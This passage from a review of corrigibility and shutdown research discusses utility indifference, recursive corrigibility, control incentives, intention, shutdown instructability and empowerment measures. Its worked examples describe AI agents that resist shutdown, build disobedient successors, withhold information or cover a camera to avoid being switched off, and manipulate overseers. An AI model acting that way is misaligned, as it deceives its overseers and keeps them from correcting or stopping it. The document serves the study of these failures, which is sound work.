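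The proofs also assume that the agent follows causal decision theory. The commenter replied that language models can choose to follow other theories, and that reinforcement learning adjusts a whole policy, not just single decisions. An agent that treated its present choice as evidence about its choices at other times might not consider each step's score separately. It could help its later selves, including by keeping them running, assuming that its earlier selves had done the same for it. Hudson thinks ordinary training will favour causal decision theory and would train for it explicitly if necessary, but isn't confident that this would be robust.

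### Extending the veto to successors

The basic transformation doesn't make an agent build obedient successors. It has the same gap as Theorem 6, because an agent that scores actions as if it will refuse every update gains nothing from machinery that obeys a button press.

Suppose a successor is worth 100 under U_N if nobody changes its goal, and making it obedient reduces utility by 0.1. An obedient successor has a 0.5 chance of receiving an update that makes it worth nothing. The agent values the obedient successor at about 50 and a disobedient one at 100. A penalty of more than 50 for building a disobedient successor would reverse this preference, but the agent would still give up as much as 50 points to build something disobedient that technically escaped the penalty.

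Hudson's extension reduces this temptation by giving the agent a veto over updates to its successors, their successors and so on. An update to any of them needs the approval of the successor being updated and all its active predecessors. The agent scores its actions as if it had used the veto, so the obedient successor is now worth 99.9. A penalty of 1 is enough to make the agent prefer the obedient successor, and escaping the penalty would gain the agent only 0.1.

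The score becomes

R_RC = Q_P(s, a_0) + δ × 1[accept],

where Q_P is calculated like Q_G but with the penalty included. Theorem 3.6 states that this goal is "recursively corrigible": the agent accepts updates and builds only successors that are themselves recursively corrigible. The penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain from a disobedient successor, so the design resolves the conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions entirely in favour of obedience.

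The theorem assumes that designers know which actions create disobedient agents. Hudson doubts that anyone will find a complete definition of creating an agent, but hopes that training can teach the concept well enough. Penalising too many actions would lower performance without making successors less obedient. Software for heavy machinery might not count as an agent, in which case the agent writing it could still leave out the shutdown code.

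Engineers would also have to build a way for each agent to veto updates to all its descendants. Because an update needs unanimous approval, one faulty agent could block corrections to all its descendants.

Hudson has also argued that obedient successors may not be fundamental to corrigibility. On this view, building a disobedient successor is one of many irreversible harms, such as starting a nuclear war, that an agent might do before anyone can correct it. Designers may do better to prevent all of them with a more general method.

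## What counts as manipulating the overseer

Each design so far removes a particular reason to interfere with the switch. More broadly, overseers want an agent that doesn't manipulate them, and proving that a design achieves this requires a definition of manipulation.

Soares and colleagues did not define manipulation. As they acknowledge, the condition in their first two theorems, that an action lowers U_N and changes the probability of a press, is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The condition covers careful work on an obedient subsystem that happens to reassure the overseers, but not a lie that doesn't lower U_N. It also doesn't cover building the arm in the coin case, because the arm raises the average U_N that the agent plans with.

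The careful work and the lie seem to differ in the agent's reason for doing them. Researchers have tried to define that reason in terms of either incentives or intentions.

### Incentives to control the overseer

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one example, a system chooses posts for a user and tries to maximize clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from the opinions to the clicks. The system can therefore get more clicks by changing the user's opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

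To test for such an incentive, suppose the system makes its best choice of posts, but the user's opinions develop as if it had chosen different ones. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions. In general, an agent has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U],

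where everything except the effect of X still follows from the optimal policy.

Farquhar and colleagues' method relies on the fact that this incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision through X to the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues also prove that if a diagram with one decision has such a path, the incentive exists for some choice of numbers. With other numbers, the effects may cancel out.

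Designers can remove the system's incentive to change a user's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. This works only if the model predicts clicks on each post separately, without including the effect of earlier posts.

An agent should respond to its shutdown switch but have no reason to influence it. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a "response incentive" if every optimal policy responds to changes in it, and they suggest that designers may want a shutdown switch to have this property.

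### What utility indifference removes

According to *Human Control*, earlier work established that indifference methods remove the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction. That claim is about a different model from the coin case, in which an agent with utility indifference builds a device that presses the agent's own switch.

The claim about incentives holds in the earlier example of an agent that can resist shutdown. If the agent takes the default action, it expects 100 under U_N without a press, and 20 plus 80 in compensation, also 100, with one. Suppose it takes the default action, but the probability of a press falls from 0.5 to 0.1, as if it had resisted. Its expected utility is still (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 100) = 100. A path leads from the action through the press to the agent's utility, but the compensation cancels the effect of the press, so the agent has no control incentive.

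In the coin case, suppose shutting down is worth 2, and the overseer presses the switch 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to the coin. With the arm in place, f is then 8, and the agent gets 10 whichever way the coin lands. Now suppose the agent builds the arm, but the switch behaves as if the agent had only watched. The agent averages 5 without a press and gets 2 + 8 = 10 with a press. Its expected utility is (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 10) = 5.5 instead of 10, so by the 2021 definition it does have an incentive to control the press.

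In the resistance example, once the agent has acted, whether the switch is pressed is unrelated to how well things go. Conditioning on no press therefore gives the same average as do(no press), which sets the switch from outside. The arm links the press to the coin, so the two calculations give different averages.

*Human Control* illustrates its claim with a diagram in which the agent imagines that its first action has no influence on the instruction. It applies the diagram to both utility indifference and causal indifference, but the diagram fits only causal indifference exactly. The paper's formula for utility indifference conditions on the absence of a shutdown request, as does the formula of Soares and colleagues. Utility indifference therefore removes the agent's incentive to change how often the shutdown button is pressed, but not its incentive to change which outcomes accompany a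 press.

Applying the 2021 definition also requires a correct causal model. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that many of the model's arrows follow from the designers' own choices. They also note that causal relationships that change are hard to express in such diagrams. The arm creates such a relationship, since the coin has no influence on the switch until the agent builds the arm. Designers who hadn't thought of arms would probably leave out the arrow from the coin to the switch and conclude that the agent was safe.

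### Intending to influence a press

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will be having lunch with Sibella. Louis intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, because he would still have planted the bomb if it had no effect on her, but not if it had no effect on Rufus.

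This simple test fails if Louis wants them both dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one, because it then implies that he intends neither death. Halpern's full definition uses a smallest set of variables such that, if they already had the values the bomb would give them, some alternative would be at least as good for Louis as planting it. Louis intends to affect every variable in that set.

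The arm example also requires the full definition. Suppose the agent only watches the coin, but the switch behaves as if the arm were there. The compensating term is then 5 − 2 = 3, and the agent averages 7.25, less than the 10 it gets from building the arm. If only the compensation takes the value it would have with the arm, watching is worth 5.5. If the switch and the compensation both behave as if the arm were there, watching is worth 10, and the agent has no further reason to build it. The agent therefore intends to affect both the press and its compensation. An agent that would have made its subsystem obedient anyway does not intend to influence its overseers by doing so.

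Whether someone intends an effect can depend on which alternative actions are considered. Halpern describes a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her.

The same problem arises when an agent reports to its overseer. Suppose the agent can say nothing, give a selective report or give a frank one. It values either report at 2, because the overseer can use the results, and values staying on at 8. Only the frank report leads the overseer to press the shutdown button, so the selective report is worth 10, silence 8 and the frank report 2. The agent gives the selective report only to inform the overseer if we compare it with silence, but only to avoid shutdown if we compare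 it with the frank report.

Calling the selective report manipulative therefore requires a baseline to compare it with. Halpern allows the alternatives to include the choice society regards as moral, which here might be the frank report. But we can't establish from the agent's probabilities and utilities that the overseer was entitled to a frank report.

Like control incentives, intentions leave out side effects. Halpern separately measures blame for an outcome, based partly on how much less likely the outcome would have been under an alternative. The worse the alternative would have been for the agent, the smaller the blame. Suppose an agent melts down a switch that had a 0.5 probability of being pressed, and would have been no worse off sparing it. Its blame for preventing the press is then 0.5, even if it only wanted the metal.

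### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* defines safe behaviour without referring to the agent's intentions. This makes the definition easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises a utility function. The paper calls an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent and its subagents would shut down after any request to do so, including requests that the overseer never actually makes.
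- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the overseer requests shutdown whenever it looks better for people, given what the overseer knows.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would do no harm on average.

The third condition excludes an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. If shutdown looks better given what the overseer knows, the overseer requests it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The result is therefore at least as good on average as always shutting down, which is harmless by the third condition.

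The definition still permits some manipulation. *Human Control* gives the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer does not have to request that this agent shut down as long as letting it continue does more good than harm.

The paper also says that such an agent can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but the definition seems to allow this in some cases. Suppose a factory run by an agent has a 1% chance of a fire worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth 20, while shutdown is worth 0. An overseer with a camera sees every fire in time to prevent the loss, so the average value is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. If the agent covers the camera, the average falls to 19.8 − 10 = 9.8, which is still better than shutdown, so a vigilant overseer lets the agent continue. The agent meets all three conditions even though it has hidden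 the fires from the overseer.

The definition measures vigilance relative to what the overseer actually knows. To exclude the covered camera, designers would also need a standard for what an overseer should know.

### Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. *Human Control* therefore defines a weaker property, "shutdown alignment", which requires the agent to shut down whenever a vigilant overseer would request it, even if no one does.

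A shutdown-aligned agent can still be manipulative. In the paper's example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The chatbot can infer from the distorted request what the user really wants, so it shuts down when it should.

The trouble appears if the user's values change. Alexander Turner proposed "non-obstruction" to explain why people want corrigible agents. An agent is non-obstructive over a range of values the overseer might have had if, whichever of those values the overseer held and acted on, they would have done at least as well with the agent as with a shutdown. If the chatbot's user cared only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to them and shutting it down would be worth 0, so the chatbot is obstructive.

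*Human Control* proves that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that doesn't make the overseer less vigilant. Part of the proof is that if an agent ever disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, one can imagine an overseer for whom that failure would be arbitrarily bad. However, non-obstruction doesn't require caution, because it compares the agent only with a shutdown, and an agent that has made shutdown disastrous can easily do better than a shutdown would.

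Every shutdown-instructable agent is also shutdown aligned. The reverse holds, in a weaker form that covers only requests the overseer actually makes, if the agent

- doesn't always shut down,
- reliably controls its own shutdown,
- is cautious, and
- can't rule out that shutdown is best when the overseer requests it or isn't vigilant.

To be certain of shutting down when it should, an agent that is unsure in this way must keep its overseer vigilant and obey the overseer.

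### Comparing four designs

The paper uses these definitions to compare three existing designs and a new one.

| Design | What the paper proves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak instructability, covering only requests that occur | The overseer stays vigilant, every instruction is possible, caution costs nothing, and the agent can obey whatever it did first |
| Causal indifference | Full instructability | The agent's best policies are cautious and keep the overseer vigilant, and an obedient policy exists |
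| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Shutdown alignment | The agent learns the overseer's values, knows what the overseer has seen and controls its own shutdown, and the overseer makes no needless requests |
| Constrained optimisation | Full instructability | An instructable policy exists, and the agent can recognise obedience, vigilance and caution |

The proof for both kinds of indifference assumes that the agent won't undermine the overseer's vigilance, which is much of what a definition of manipulation was supposed to help show.

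CIRL can fail because an agent that understands its overseer's mistakes has little reason to prevent them. In the paper's example, an overseer wants one of three things, and manipulation shifts their request to the next item on the list. An agent that expects this can manipulate the overseer, then undo the shift, and get an average utility of slightly more than 2/3. But if manipulation doesn't affect the overseer as the agent expects, the average is −2/3. An agent that leaves the overseer alone and does as it is told gets 2/3 in either case.

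The new design, constrained optimisation, picks the highest-reward policy that meets the three conditions, so its guarantee follows directly from its definition. But vigilance and caution both depend on the overseer's true utility function, and if designers could write that down, they would need a switch much less. *Human Control* suggests partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, using lie-detection tools and penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse.

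### Warnings and provocations

Thorstad thinks the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances, so he would let an agent encourage its own shutdown to avert a catastrophe. Shutdown instructability allows this too, since a vigilant overseer may request shutdown more often than necessary.

Suppose an agent discovers that its plan might kill people and warns its overseer so that the overseer will press the shutdown switch. By Halpern's definition, the agent intends to influence whether the switch is pressed. An agent that sets fire to a building so that its overseer will press the switch has the same intention. If both agents act only because they want to be shut down, both also have an instrumental control incentive. A ban on either this intention or this incentive would therefore forbid the warning as well as the fire.

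The warning is about a danger that already exists, whereas the fire creates one. A definition based on this difference could depend on whether the overseer would have made the same choice with accurate information and no interference. But it would have to specify how much information the overseer would have and what counts as interference.

### Measuring the overseer's power

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AI models whose overriding goal is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms had developed the idea in a series of online essays, where he treats manipulation as roughly the opposite of empowerment. On this view, a person has power over something to the extent that acting on their values gets them what they want. Manipulation blocks this, whether by locking a door, telling a lie or changing what the person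 wants.

Harms thinks treating shutdown as a separate problem was a mistake. An agent that is indifferent to its off switch might still kill its overseers for unrelated reasons. He expects reliable shutdown to require an agent that wants its overseer to be in control more generally.

He also tried to turn this idea into a formula. One simple way to measure power along these lines is to ask how much an overseer with values v gains because the agent responds to v and not to some other values w:

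power = average of [v(outcome if the overseer has v) − v(outcome if the overseer has w)].

An agent that does the same thing whatever its overseer wants scores 0, even if the overseer likes the result. Suppose an overseer is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An agent that serves whichever drink the overseer asks for scores 1 − 0 = 1.

However, the agent can also raise its score by making the alternative worse, so that the overseer's wishes matter more. Suppose that whenever it serves tea or coffee, it destroys the world's supply of the other drink, which harms everyone who wants that one. The overseer, who cares about only one of the drinks, still gets 1. But if they had wanted the other drink, the agent would have destroyed the one they actually care about, and that outcome would be worth, say, −9 by their actual values. The score therefore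 rises to 1 − (−9) = 10.

Online critics of Harms's measure raised a worry of this kind. Harms had said from the start that his formula almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility, and he later accepted that this first attempt had failed. Another objection is that an agent devoted to its overseer's power would be easier to misuse than one with good values of its own. It is also unclear how the agent should treat the overseer's future values. One suggestion is that it should protect them from manipulation if the overseer currently wants it to, but this wouldn't protect an overseer who hasn't thought about the matter.

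Any such measure also needs a baseline. Harms imagines a robot on a grid with a person who may want to plant a flag on any square. If the baseline is a robot that never moves, a robot that stays where it started counts as obstructing nobody, even if it is standing in the person's way. If the baseline is an empty grid, the same robot counts as an obstacle, and it has to guess where the person wants to go in order to keep out of the way.

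In conversation, the agent can also stay silent, but the overseer needs information to decide whether to press the switch. If the agent speaks, even true statements can mislead the overseer or distract from something important. We can use decision theory to find the agent's best action under any of these baselines, but not to determine which one represents what the overseer would choose without the agent's interference.
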